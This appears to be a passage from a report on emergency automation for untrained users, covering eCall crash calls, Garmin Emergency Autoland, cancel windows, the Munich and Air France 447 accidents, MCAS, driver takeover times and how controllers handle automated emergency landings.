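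Most serious crashes are reported quickly. Among fatal crashes in Finland without an eCall, about 85% led to an emergency call within roughly five minutes. When both an automatic eCall and an ordinary call reported a crash with injuries, the ordinary call came less than five minutes after the eCall in 92% of cases. Automatic calling mainly helps in the few crashes that would otherwise go unnoticed for longer.

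Mesimäki and colleagues estimated that automatic eCall saved about one life in Finland from 2019 to 2023. They estimated that 2.9 people were seriously injured in crashes where eCall saved at least five minutes. They assumed that faster help could have saved 36% of them, because about 36% of people who die in road crashes do not die immediately. This assumption is rough, since many people who survive the first few minutes have injuries that no ambulance crew could treat in time. The estimate also leaves out calls routed through manufacturers and calls made with the button.

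De Winkel used detailed investigations of fatal crashes to estimate that eCall could prevent 2.3% of Dutch road deaths if every car had it, with yearly figures ranging from 0.9% to 3.5%. The EU's often-quoted figure of up to 4% goes back to a 1990s project. None of these figures comes from comparing outcomes for people with and without eCall.

The direct comparisons of response times conflict. De Winkel cites Finnish data showing that help took an average of 22 minutes to arrive with eCall and 25 without it. In Sweden, the government agency Trafikanalys (2024) found average response times of 14.0 minutes with an automatic alarm and 11.9 without. Deaths were also slightly more common with the alarm, at 1.8% compared with 1.3%, though the margins of error overlapped.

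This does not show that eCall slows down ambulances. Cars send automatic calls after hard impacts, so those crashes are probably more serious than average, and they may also be more remote. Counting response time from the first emergency call, as the Finnish rescue services do, also leaves out the time between the crash and the call, which eCall is meant to shorten. A fair test would compare crashes of similar severity in similar places and measure response time from the impact.

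### How long to wait for someone to cancel

The right cancel window depends on how much harm a delay does and how easily someone can stop the system later. The table compares several windows. Its aircraft figures come from *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a paper by the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA).

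| System | Trigger | Time to respond | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency autoland | Button | 0 to 10 seconds, depending on the aircraft | It takes control and lands |
| Emergency autoland | Automatic | About 2 minutes | It takes control and lands |
| Airbus automatic emergency descent | Loss of cabin pressure | 15 seconds | The autopilot descends |
| Apple crash detection, at launch | Signs of a crash | About 20 seconds | The device calls for help |
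| Google crash detection | Signs of a crash | About 60 seconds | The phone calls for help |
| OnSite defibrillator | Shockable rhythm | 30 seconds | It disarms without a shock |

The crash detection and cockpit systems act when the user doesn't respond, because the lack of response may mean that person needs help. The defibrillator doesn't deliver a shock until the rescuer presses the button, because the rescuer may be holding back while someone is touching the patient.

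An aircraft in steady flight loses little by waiting two minutes, and the wait gives a distracted pilot time to notice the warning. After a loss of pressure at high altitude, the crew may have less than a minute before they can no longer think clearly, so a long wait would defeat the purpose. When a person presses the button, they have already judged that something is wrong, so the delay mainly guards against accidental presses. Judging by the eCall figures, accidental presses may deserve more attention than designers expect, although far fewer people are within reach of an autoland button.

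A cancel window is less important if a competent person can still stop the system after it has acted. A pilot can switch off emergency autoland at any time with the autopilot disconnect button. IFATCA notes that the aircraft normally flies straight and level for 25 seconds before its first turn, which in practice gives the pilot extra time to do so.

### The Cirrus over Austin

A pilot flying alone in a Cirrus SF50, a small jet with the registration N442CV, needed some of that extra time on September 14, 2024. An unknown object struck the jet as it approached Austin, Texas. Emergency autoland then activated twice, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2024).

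The jet was about 1,540 feet above the ground and flying at 167 knots when the first warning appeared. The warning lasted 10 seconds, then autoland took over for about 10 seconds until someone deactivated it. The warning came back four or five seconds later, and after another 10 seconds autoland took over again. It controlled the jet for 9 seconds and then stayed off. The pilot landed without further trouble.

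The preliminary report does not establish what activated the system. One of the two automatic triggers requires a minute in the automatic levelling mode, and the other requires an emergency descent through 15,000 feet, but the jet was far too low for the second. The impact damaged a sun visor near the top of the windscreen, about two feet in front of the overhead autoland button. An accidental press or an electrical fault near the button is therefore plausible, but the report confirms neither.

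Both cancel windows expired, although the pilot was conscious and at the controls. Ten seconds is not long for someone flying near the ground who has just heard something hit the windscreen. The harm was slight because the pilot could still stop autoland after it started.

The second activation suggests that the system could give a longer warning before restarting itself after a pilot has switched it off. Switching it off is strong evidence that the pilot is not incapacitated. A passenger would still need to be able to restart it at once, in case the pilot collapsed a minute later.

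A false activation can be much more serious if the person on board does not recognise it. In November 2022, corrosion in another SF50 triggered an autopilot mode connected with the aircraft's emergency parachute. According to the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Cirrus SF50 Vision Jet G2 N15VJ, Friday 25 November 2022*, the pilot probably did not realise which mode was on and thought the aircraft was beyond recovery, so he released the parachute. The FAA later ordered operators to disable that mode on all SF50s. The display had indicated the mode, but that was not enough even for a trained pilot under pressure. A passenger would need to hear in plain words what the aircraft was doing and whether to touch anything.

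### Alarms for trained staff

An alarm for a trained supervisor can use a lower threshold because a false alarm usually does less harm. A nurse whose patient monitor sounds can look at the patient, see that a sensor has slipped off and silence the alarm within seconds, with no machine action to undo.

But false alarms do more harm as they accumulate. Staff who hear many of them respond more slowly or stop responding, which is known as alarm fatigue. A designer who considers each alarm separately will set the threshold too low, because every false alarm also makes staff a little less likely to act on the next real one.

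Most untrained users will never hear enough alarms to tire of them. A driver may go a lifetime without an automatic eCall, though a skier whose phone calls the emergency services every weekend will probably turn the feature off. Dispatchers are more likely to tire of false alarms, because they receive them from everyone's devices. Finnish dispatchers told Mesimäki and colleagues that eCalls were still fairly rare and that there were not yet enough false ones to be a problem, but some worried about what would happen as more cars carried the system. If dispatchers began to assume that a silent eCall came from a child playing with the button, an automatic call would no longer help an unconscious driver.

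## Reaching a safe end without a supervisor: emergency autoland

An automatic crash call succeeds once a dispatcher knows where to send help. An aircraft whose only pilot has collapsed cannot wait for help to arrive, so the automation has to land it without assistance from anyone on board. Garmin, an American maker of aircraft electronics, designed Emergency Autoland to do this. Passengers can land safely without doing anything, but the system omits several things a pilot would do, and people outside the aircraft have to compensate for most of these omissions.

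### From the button to the cabin door

One way to start the system is to press its button. According to *Emergency Autoland* (Franklin, 2021), an article for the EU's aviation safety agency, the button is at the top of the instrument panel in the Piper M600 and on the ceiling between the front seats in the Cirrus jet. A passenger in the back may have to climb forward to reach it. The Epic E1000 AX avoids this problem by having several buttons, which no other model has, according to Epic's chief executive, quoted in *Epic E1000 AX Autoland Earns FAA Certification* (Ryan, 2026).

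The system can also start by itself after erratic flying or an emergency descent. According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), if the cabin loses pressure, the autopilot first turns the aircraft 90 degrees left and descends to 15,000 feet, unless the manufacturer has chosen other settings. A pilot who has passed out from lack of oxygen may recover in the thicker air. If nobody responds, autoland takes over. IFATCA notes that some manufacturers may also have autoland start when the pilot has not touched anything for a set time, which can differ between day and night.

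Once active, the system sets the transponder, the device that identifies the aircraft to radar, to the emergency code 7700. A synthetic voice calls "Mayday" three times on the last frequency the pilot used, gives the aircraft's registration and asks listeners to stand by. Unless high ground is near, the system then flies level for 25 seconds, which gives controllers time to start moving other traffic. A second message gives the aircraft's position, the chosen airport and runway, and the minutes until landing.

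The system looks for airports within 200 nautical miles (370 km), or within the aircraft's remaining endurance if that is less. Twin & Turbine's *Garmin Autoland*, an account of a demonstration flight before certification, reports that the software weighs runway length, weather, terrain, fuel, airspace and whether there is a control tower, and ranks the airports in less than a second. Each aircraft's manufacturer sets the weights. Piper wanted 5,000 feet of runway for the M600 but would accept 4,500 if there was nothing better. If the aircraft is already in rain heavier than the limit, the system relaxes the limit and carries on, while still steering around heavy rain ahead.

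Garmin's test pilots reviewed these choices until they agreed they would have made the same ones. This advance review replaces a supervisor's judgment of the computer's decisions, so the passenger is not asked to approve the airport.

If no airport qualifies, the aircraft keeps flying while the system searches. It may climb, but by default no higher than 12,500 feet. Franklin thinks there is almost no chance of lacking a qualifying airport in Europe. It is more likely over an ocean.

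Within 15 seconds of activation, the cockpit screens change to displays a passenger can read. Plane & Pilot's *The Garmin Autoland Activation Sequence* describes these displays, which confirm that autoland is active, label the speed and altitude in words, and show a simple map and a reminder to fasten seat belts. Spoken announcements accompany them. Anyone in a front seat with a headset can talk to controllers by pressing the touchscreen, which displays the aircraft's registration and advice to speak clearly and slowly.

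The most important instruction for the flight is to keep hands and feet off the controls, which move by themselves. Franklin warns that the system may not work if something blocks them. A pilot who has slumped forward could do this, and a passenger might have to pull a heavy, unconscious person back from the controls. Franklin advises pilots to brief their passengers before the flight, but a design for untrained users cannot rely on that briefing, so the screens and the voice have to tell passengers everything they need to know.

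The aircraft descends to the final approach fix, the point where the last straight run to the runway begins. If it arrives too high, it circles to lose height. It can switch to another airport if the weather worsens before it passes the fix, but after that it will land. It flies slightly faster than the handbook speed, to allow for ice on the wings or sudden changes in wind.

Satellite positioning guides the aircraft down the approach slope, but Garmin found that it gave mixed results close to the ground. Its engineers added a radar altimeter, which measures height above the surface, to time the flare, the raising of the nose just before touchdown. They practised on imaginary runways 5,000 feet above the Kansas plains, where the aircraft could "land" hundreds of times and a badly timed flare did no damage.

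On the ground, the system steers along the centreline with the rudder and brakes, easing the brakes if the wheels slip. Once the aircraft has stopped, the system shuts down the engine on most installations, and the screens show how to undo the seat belts and open the door.

### Why it stops on the runway

Autoland stops the aircraft on the runway centreline and shuts down the engine, whereas a pilot would normally turn off the runway so that others could use it. Autoland cannot do this because it cannot detect vehicles and people or follow a controller's directions around the airport. The centreline is the last part of the journey it can navigate with only a database and a satellite signal. Stopping there also puts the aircraft where rescuers expect it, and shutting down the engine lets passengers get out without the danger of a turning propeller.

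The stopped aircraft blocks the runway until someone moves it. According to the FAA, the system keeps broadcasting on the local frequency, every 90 seconds, that a disabled aircraft is on the runway. Stopping there is safe only if nobody else lands on the same runway. A tower controller can make sure of that, but at an airfield without a tower it depends on other pilots listening to the right frequency. This is a good reason for the system to prefer airports with towers.

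If the satellite signal disappears, the system has no safe end state. It flies the aircraft straight on and does not try to land until the signal returns. This is sensible during a short gap, because guessing the runway's position would be more dangerous than waiting. But if the signal never returns, the aircraft will fly on until it runs out of fuel or hits higher ground. A pilot in clear weather could land by looking out of the window. By the standard of the Stanford proposal on driverless cars, straight flight is therefore the best this system can manage, but it is not good enough for the people on board. Their remaining option is to find a headset and have someone on the ground teach them to fly.

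### What the system leaves to other people

The FAA lists what emergency autoland does not do. The table shows who can compensate for the main omissions and when that may fail.

| What the system does not do | Who or what can cover it | When the cover may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Check notices of closed runways | Newer software, for airports clearly marked as closed; otherwise controllers and airport staff | Older software, or an airfield with no staff |
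| See and avoid other aircraft | Controllers, who move the other traffic; other pilots | Another aircraft has no radio or is on a different frequency |
| Change its route when controllers ask | Controllers, who clear the route it has chosen | There is no time or space to move everyone else |
| Avoid restricted and military areas | Controllers, who can alert whoever is using the area | The warning arrives too late |
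| Detect people and equipment on the runway | Airport staff, who can clear it | Nobody hears the broadcasts |
| Receive reports of a slippery runway | The anti-skid braking and a long runway | The only suitable runway is short and icy |
| Turn on the aircraft's lights | The pilot, if they were already on; radar | At night, at an airfield without a tower |
| Update its own terrain database | The owner, before the flight | The owner has let it go out of date |

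In 2020 the autoland system did not account for closed runways. The Civil Aviation Authority reports that recent versions read digital notices and will not choose an airport if a notice clearly marks it as closed. Not every aircraft has these versions, and some may still choose an airport with a closed runway.

The most worrying gap is that autoland will land even if the runway is blocked, whereas a pilot who saw a truck ahead would climb away and try again. The passengers cannot help, since switching the system off near the ground would leave nobody flying. Somebody has to move the truck, and the broadcasts usually give them several minutes to do it.

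Most of the people in the middle column are trained. Emergency autoland removes the trained supervisor on board but still needs trained people elsewhere, especially for anything that requires seeing what is happening at that moment. These people cannot supervise the system in the usual sense because they cannot overrule it. In a 2020 notice, the FAA warned controllers that an aircraft using autoland might not answer their calls. The current manual, the FAA's *Chapter 10. Emergencies*, lists the information the aircraft may transmit and tells controllers to give maximum assistance to any aircraft in distress. IFATCA argues that it is still unclear who is responsible for separating other traffic from the aircraft.

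### Collision alerts

Many aircraft carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS). If two aircraft get dangerously close, it gives the pilots a "resolution advisory", an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

Published accounts conflict on whether autoland follows these instructions. The FAA states that TCAS is not linked to autoland. The Civil Aviation Authority states that autoland will not respond to an advisory. It warns that the other aircraft's instruction may then reverse, so a crew that has started to climb would have to descend. IFATCA states in its 2026 paper that the aircraft can comply.

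The regulators' version is better supported. IFATCA does not name a model that complies, and its only reference for that passage is the Twin & Turbine article, which never mentions TCAS. The FAA was describing the first three aircraft with the system, the Piper M600, the Daher TBM 940 and the Cirrus SF50. The Civil Aviation Authority wrote when six types had the system, and made no exception for any of them.

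Those six types should therefore be assumed not to respond. Garmin has since gained approval for more types, including the Embraer Phenom 300EV in 2026 (Walsh, 2026, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*). A newer installation could respond, but unless its flight manual shows that it does, other pilots and controllers should assume that an aircraft under autoland will not move out of the way.

### Airline autoland and the Munich accident

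If something goes wrong during an airline autoland, the crew who set it up and monitor it can land by hand or "go around", which means breaking off the landing and climbing away for another attempt.

The airport has to be ready too, because another aircraft near the localizer antenna can distort its signal. When visibility is very poor, airports switch to Category II or III operations, in which controllers leave larger gaps between aircraft to protect the signal. In better conditions, under Category I, they leave smaller gaps because they expect pilots to land by eye.

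On November 3, 2011, the captain of a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 chose to use autoland at Munich under Category I conditions. Aerossurance's *B777 in Autoland Mode Left Runway When Another Aircraft Interfered* (2018) reports the German accident investigators' findings. The crew knew the extra protections were not in place but did not tell the controller they planned an automatic landing. The controller therefore let a smaller jet take off ahead of them, and it passed in front of the antenna as the 777 crossed the start of the runway.

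The 777 was about 50 feet up when it began to bank left. The crew realised at about 30 feet that something was wrong, and the captain pressed the buttons for a go-around, but nothing happened. The left wheels had touched down, which had switched off the go-around mode, and the crew had not noticed. The autopilot was still steering and took the aircraft off the left side of the runway at 123 knots. The crew's pressure on the rudder pedals eventually disconnected it. The 777 then swung back across the runway and stopped in the grass on the other side, and nobody was hurt.

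The aircraft's own checks could not have caught the error because its three receivers all picked up the same distorted signal and so agreed with one another. The monitors on the ground did not detect it because the disturbance was so short. A radio call telling the controller about the automatic landing would have prevented the accident. The air traffic service told the investigators that he would have held the smaller jet back if he had known. The investigators also blamed the airline's manual, which let crews use autoland in these conditions without considering whether the ground was ready.

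This mistake would not have happened with emergency autoland, which announces the automatic landing without anyone having to remember and steers by satellite instead of the localizer. But it shares the underlying weakness, because it also depends on a signal from outside the aircraft. A passenger is unlikely to notice a 3.5-degree bank at 50 feet, and the Munich crew, who did notice, still could not keep the aircraft on the runway.

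### The first real emergency

The emergency on December 20, 2025 began as two pilots climbed out of Aspen, Colorado, in a King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop (N479BR). The cabin suddenly lost pressure at 23,000 feet, according to the operator's account in Thurber's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation*. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and autoland steered the aircraft toward Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

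One automatic message gave the aircraft's position as two miles from the airport, with 19 minutes until landing, presumably because it still had to descend a long way. It flew a wide circle before lining up. Meanwhile, the tower controller told another pilot to make a full stop instead of taking off again, and warned that the King Air would probably stop on the runway. The controller cleared the King Air to land on any runway, without knowing whether anyone could hear. By the time the King Air was two miles from landing, the controller was telling another pilot that the airport was closed.

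According to the operator, the pilots left the system on partly because of its "binary (all-or-nothing)" function. They apparently could not keep the automatic flying and turn off the rest, such as the automatic messages. This is a drawback for two pilots dealing with a pressure failure, but an advantage for a passenger, who does not have to know which functions are on.

The messages reported "pilot incapacitation" because their wording is fixed and describes the usual reason for an activation rather than what the system has detected. The mistake did little harm here, because the aircraft needed priority anyway. But the Civil Aviation Authority tells airports to assume a medical emergency on board, and someone preparing for an unconscious pilot may be less ready for a fire. "Pilot may be incapacitated" would be accurate and just as easy to understand.

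On this flight, the system started without anyone pressing a button and landed without help, so it would probably have done the same if the pilots had been unconscious and a passenger had sat in the back doing nothing. The flight doesn't show how well passengers would cope if they had to act, because nobody had to realise that the pilot was ill, find the button, move a body away from the controls or resist the urge to grab them.

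It also remains the only case. More than 800 aircraft had Autoland in the middle of 2024. Fliegerfaust's *Garmin Autoland system* reports roughly 1,700 by Garmin's count after the Colorado landing, and there were more than 2,500 in October 2026. Walsh adds that these cover more than 15 models and that nearly 250 of the aircraft had the system fitted after delivery. Garmin calls the Colorado landing the first "start-to-finish" use in an emergency, which excludes the brief activations over Austin in 2024.

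A single success is weak evidence of reliability. A system that failed 19 times out of 20 would still have a 5% chance of succeeding on its first attempt. Showing with 95% confidence that a system works at least 95% of the time would take 59 successes in a row. For now, the evidence that Garmin's system can land has to come mainly from testing, and Garmin had made 800 test flights in the M600 alone by spring 2019.

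### A passenger without the button

Most people whose pilot collapses will not have emergency autoland. On October 4, 2024, a 78-year-old pilot lost consciousness at 20,000 feet while flying a King Air C90A from Henderson, Nevada, to Monterey, California. The only passenger had no pilot's certificate. Wilder (2026), in *NTSB*, summarises the National Transportation Safety Board's final report.

The passenger gave the pilot CPR and then radioed air traffic control, which helped them navigate and operate the aircraft. They flew a straight-in approach to Bakersfield and landed. The aircraft was undamaged, although Business Jet Traveler's *Passenger Lands King Air C90 after Pilot Medical Issue* reports that it ran off the runway onto grass. The pilot died of the cardiac arrest.

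FLYING Magazine's *Pilots on Ground Coach Passenger in Landing King Air* reports that the airport director described "a passenger with knowledge but no pilot's certificate", so this passenger was not quite an untrained user. The runway was also 11,000 feet long, according to AVweb's *Wife Took Over When Pilot-Husband Incapacitated* (2024). That is more than twice the length Piper wanted for the M600, and it leaves a lot of room for a late touchdown. Collecting stories like this one would not show how likely other passengers are to land safely, because a passenger who fails may leave no account of what they tried.

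The aircraft turned towards Bakersfield at about 1 p.m. and landed at around 1:40. One person probably could not have flown it and kept up chest compressions during that time. With autoland, the passenger could have pressed a button and gone back to the compressions, taking care to keep clear of the controls. The pilot would probably still have died, because a defibrillator shock, if one could have helped, was still a long way off. A defibrillator in the cabin might have helped the pilot more than autoland, which would mainly have removed the danger to the passenger.

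## Handing over: back to a trained supervisor or out to professionals elsewhere

Automation for trained supervisors hands control back to the person watching it. When an airliner's autopilot reaches its limits, for example, it disconnects and the pilots have to fly. Automation for untrained users keeps control until it reaches a safe end state, and hands the emergency over to professionals elsewhere, who may have to clear a runway, send an ambulance or treat a patient. Emergency autoland has no pilot to rely on, so it flies the aircraft until it has stopped on a runway, and broadcasts its plan to controllers on the way.

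Handing control back to a trained supervisor tends to come at a bad moment, because automation usually disengages when something has gone wrong. The handover succeeds only if the supervisor can understand the problem and act in the time left. Alerting professionals elsewhere is less hurried, since the machine is still in control, but the message has to reach someone who knows how to respond.

### How watching erodes the ability to take over

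Bainbridge argued that automation erodes the abilities a supervisor needs to take over when it fails, including manual skill. Experienced plant operators can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators make it swing above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time only watching may perform like a beginner. Such an operator also finds it hard to tell whether a swinging reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Yet a fault serious enough to require a takeover probably calls for unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

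Knowledge fades in a similar way. People most easily remember what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge mentioned a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

A supervisor who has not been controlling the process also lacks a current picture of it, and has not made the predictions and decisions that someone in control would already have made to guide the next action. Building up that picture takes time, so a supervisor who has to take over quickly must act on very little information.

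Watching more carefully does not solve the problem, because even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Keeping a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The automation can also hide a growing fault by correcting for it until the fault is too large to correct. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously rather than get gradually worse.

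Bainbridge proposed a short period of manual control in every shift or, where that was impractical, practice on a simulator. Well-rehearsed responses can give supervisors more time, but they can't rehearse for faults that nobody has foreseen. Supervisors of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least practice. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review with case studies from three fields, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the problems Bainbridge described remained.

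None of these remedies helps an untrained user, who has no skill to maintain.

### How long drivers take to resume control

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, measured how quickly 26 people in a simulator took control when an automated car asked them to. The drivers were either monitoring the car or reading a newspaper. There was no emergency, and they could resume control in their own time. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At the simulated speed of 70 mph, a car travels about 60 metres in the shortest time and 800 metres in the longest. Drivers reading a newspaper took longer, and their times varied more.

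Eriksson and Stanton advised designers to allow for the whole range of drivers, not just the average. They also warned against using deadlines from emergency experiments for routine takeovers. A driver who has only seven seconds may swerve or brake harshly. This is acceptable if it avoids a crash, but in a routine takeover it creates a new danger.

The averages are much shorter. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the means for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so it partly reflects how long people chose to take. The table gives some of the differences that Zhang and colleagues found within experiments. The "time budget" is the time from the request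 until the automation reaches its limit.

| Comparison | Difference in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget, compared with a shorter one | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | 1.19 seconds slower |
| A second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |
| A request with sound or vibration, compared with a visual one only | 1.41 seconds faster |

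The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration come from five or fewer studies each. The effect of practice matters especially in real driving, where someone may go months before their first takeover request. Only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car, and participants in a simulator know that a mistake will not hurt anyone.

Two reviews disagree about whether urgency makes people take over faster. Zhang and colleagues found that people took over faster in more urgent situations, but *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates urgent requests with takeover times that are 36.7% longer. The results may differ because an urgent-sounding request is different from an imminent collision. Zhang and colleagues' finding has better support because they reached it by three methods, one of which compared conditions within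 the same experiment. Both reviews found that people take longer when they have more time.

A driver can take over quickly but badly. The smaller review found that shorter takeover times were associated with harder acceleration or braking, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. Researchers often measure takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees, but that input doesn't show that the driver has understood the situation.

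Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and proposed dividing the time budget into two parts:

Time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer gives the driver time to act safely after the first input. In the studies they compared, the recommended time budgets left an average buffer of 6.00 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds, so the buffer made up most of the budget. A minority of drivers need much longer than average to take over. But if the budget is very long, a driver who sees nothing wrong may treat the early request as a false alarm. They therefore favour adjusting the budget to the driver and the situation, which requires the car to predict the takeover time before it makes the request.

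Some cars give the driver almost no time to take over. In real-vehicle tests, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* measured an average of 0.56 seconds between the takeover request and the moment the car left its lane for one car, and 0.47 seconds for another. Few people could respond that quickly, so the driver would have to notice the problem without the warning.

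### Air France 447

Early on June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, with two copilots at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds later, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation authority BEA, explains why the handover failed.

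The engines and flight controls still worked. Designers had expected pilots who lost their airspeed readings to steady the aircraft, recognise the problem and follow a procedure for setting pitch and power. Instead, the pilot flying made excessive rolling movements and pulled the nose up sharply. Within a minute, the aircraft had left the range of conditions in which it could fly normally. It then stalled, meaning its wings could no longer produce enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but the crew never recognised the stall.

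A pilot was moving the controls well within the first minute, so by takeover time alone this handover succeeded. But the copilots had never practised manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. They also had to work out what was wrong. The disconnection was obvious, as Bainbridge wanted, but no failure message clearly reported its cause, even though the aircraft's computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed.

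The stall warning was also hard to interpret. It depended on the angle at which air met the wings, and the system rejected that measurement when the indicated speed fell below 60 knots. The warning could therefore stop while the aircraft was still stalled.

According to the BEA, the safety model assumed that a crew would first control the aircraft and then diagnose the fault. On flight 447, losing control made diagnosis impossible, so the failure of the first safeguard also disabled the second.

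### The pilot response behind MCAS

Boeing made a similar assumption about the 737 MAX. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. It worked only when the pilots were flying by hand, so it did not hand over control in the usual sense. The pilots were still the fallback if it acted wrongly. They could stop or reverse its movements with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again after five seconds.

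According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing expected pilots to recognise the unwanted movement readily, counter it with the normal controls, remove the extra control force at once and follow a memorised procedure. On that basis, it classed the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator, but the simulation reproduced only the movement that MCAS would cause and left out the sensor fault that might trigger it. That fault would also shake the control column to warn of a stall and trigger alerts about conflicting speeds and altitudes. The pilots in the simulator therefore had an easier problem to diagnose than the pilots who later met the fault in flight.

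On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with one sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the other. Over the last six minutes, the automatic system pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew countered it each time, but not fully the last few times, and the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. On the aircraft's previous flight, another crew had faced the same fault. The captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim, turned it back on, saw the problem return and disconnected it again. The crew then trimmed the aircraft manually for the rest of the flight.

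The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed on March 10, 2019, also appear to have used the cutout switches. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling hard on the controls. The flight data suggest that the electric trim was working again about half a minute before the crash. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

The NTSB found that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, although one landed safely. It recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a fault could produce when they predict what pilots will do, and that the FAA develop better ways of testing those predictions. It also compared the crews' difficulties with those on Air France 447, where a series of messages had not helped the pilots find the right procedure.

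The estimated risk depends heavily on how pilots are predicted to respond. If an automatic system fails dangerously on one flight in 100,000, one flight in 10 million will end in disaster if pilots rescue 99% of those flights, and one in a million if they rescue only 90%. The rescue rate also has to come from tests of the actual failure, because a fault that disables the automation may confuse the pilots as well.

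### The ordinary driver as fallback

Conditionally automated driving (Level 3) is hard to classify under this distinction. The driver has a licence but may have had no training in supervising automation, and the design permits them to stop watching the road. They can probably drive well enough once they understand the traffic around them, but it is difficult to get them to that point before the automation reaches its limit.

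UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane-keeping systems, uses both patterns in turn. The car must ask the driver to take over and, if the driver does not respond, stop itself with a minimal-risk manoeuvre. The simulator in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, a study of drivers waking from sleep, follows a similar sequence, though not the regulation's exact terms. The car raises the driver's reclined seat, displays a red steering wheel and announces that the automation will switch off in 30 seconds. A warning tone sounds every 5 seconds and becomes continuous for the last 5. If the driver has still not taken over, the car stops.

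A takeover request is automation for trained supervisors, because it needs a capable driver to act. If nobody responds, the car brings itself to a stop under control, which is automation for untrained users. But stopping in a motorway lane is not safe, and someone who sleeps through 30 seconds of alarms may be ill, so the car should also aim for the shoulder and call for help.

A driver who responds badly may be in more danger than one who doesn't respond at all. If a half-awake driver grabs the wheel and the car treats this as a takeover, the manoeuvre will end while the driver still needs it. A safer design would check that the driver is looking at the road and steering sensibly before handing back control.

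### Handing an aircraft on to controllers

Emergency autoland never gives control to the people on the ground, but they have to act on its messages. According to Franklin, the system sends two messages on the pilot's last frequency, then moves to the international emergency frequency, 121.5 MHz, and broadcasts every five minutes. Once it is within 12 nautical miles of the chosen airport and 10,000 feet of its elevation, it switches to a local frequency and broadcasts every three minutes. It waits for a gap in other transmissions before it starts.

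IFATCA, the controllers' federation, identified several weaknesses in such handovers in its April 2026 paper. No standard international message or phraseology exists for announcing that an aircraft is flying itself in an emergency. The aircraft's behaviour also varies between systems. After a loss of cabin pressure, Dassault's automatic descent mode turns the aircraft 90 degrees left, while Airbus's system either holds its heading or moves about three nautical miles to the right of its route. A controller who doesn't know which system is on board cannot predict which way the aircraft will go.

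In many areas, controllers do not have to listen to the emergency frequency, and some cannot. Franklin notes that people on board can transmit on this frequency after the first automatic messages. The controller responsible for the area may therefore not hear a passenger's call for help. The call also cancels or delays any automatic broadcast that is due.

A controller who misses part of a pilot's message can answer "say again". IFATCA reports that nobody has established whether automatic systems will be able to respond to this request. The managers of SOLO, a European research project led by Airbus, told its advisers that they had not considered such a function, but that the information is repeated several times within a few minutes. That may be enough for their design, but Garmin's system repeats its message every five minutes, so a controller could wait that long for a missing runway number.

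SOLO studies what should happen when the only pilot of an airliner collapses. A related project, RESPONSE, also covers flights on which both pilots are incapacitated. At a SOLO meeting in December 2025, participants suggested a special transponder code for pilot incapacitation, with a label on the controller's screen. The label would be a valuable addition to the radio messages because it would stay visible however busy the frequency was.

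Simulations by the German air traffic service DFS and the Spanish research centre CRIDA tested other parts of the handover. DFS stopped other traffic from using the runway when the aircraft was 25 nautical miles away, while CRIDA suggested 50. At an average of 200 knots, the runway would be closed for 7.5 minutes in the first case and 15 in the second. The aircraft followed an agreed section of its route for seven minutes if it was cruising, or three if it was already near the airport, whereas Garmin's system normally flies straight for only 25 seconds.

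Controllers in the simulations used the broadcasts on the emergency frequency to build a good shared understanding of what was happening. But IFATCA considers the simulations unrealistically "perfect", with lighter workloads than real controllers would have. It is also unclear how well controllers would cope with an unexpected emergency.

The controllers in CRIDA's trials did not want to handle an aircraft with no working pilot unless the airline had staff on the ground to help. These staff could explain the aircraft's condition and plans, but participants worried that passing messages through a supervisor would be slow and prone to error.

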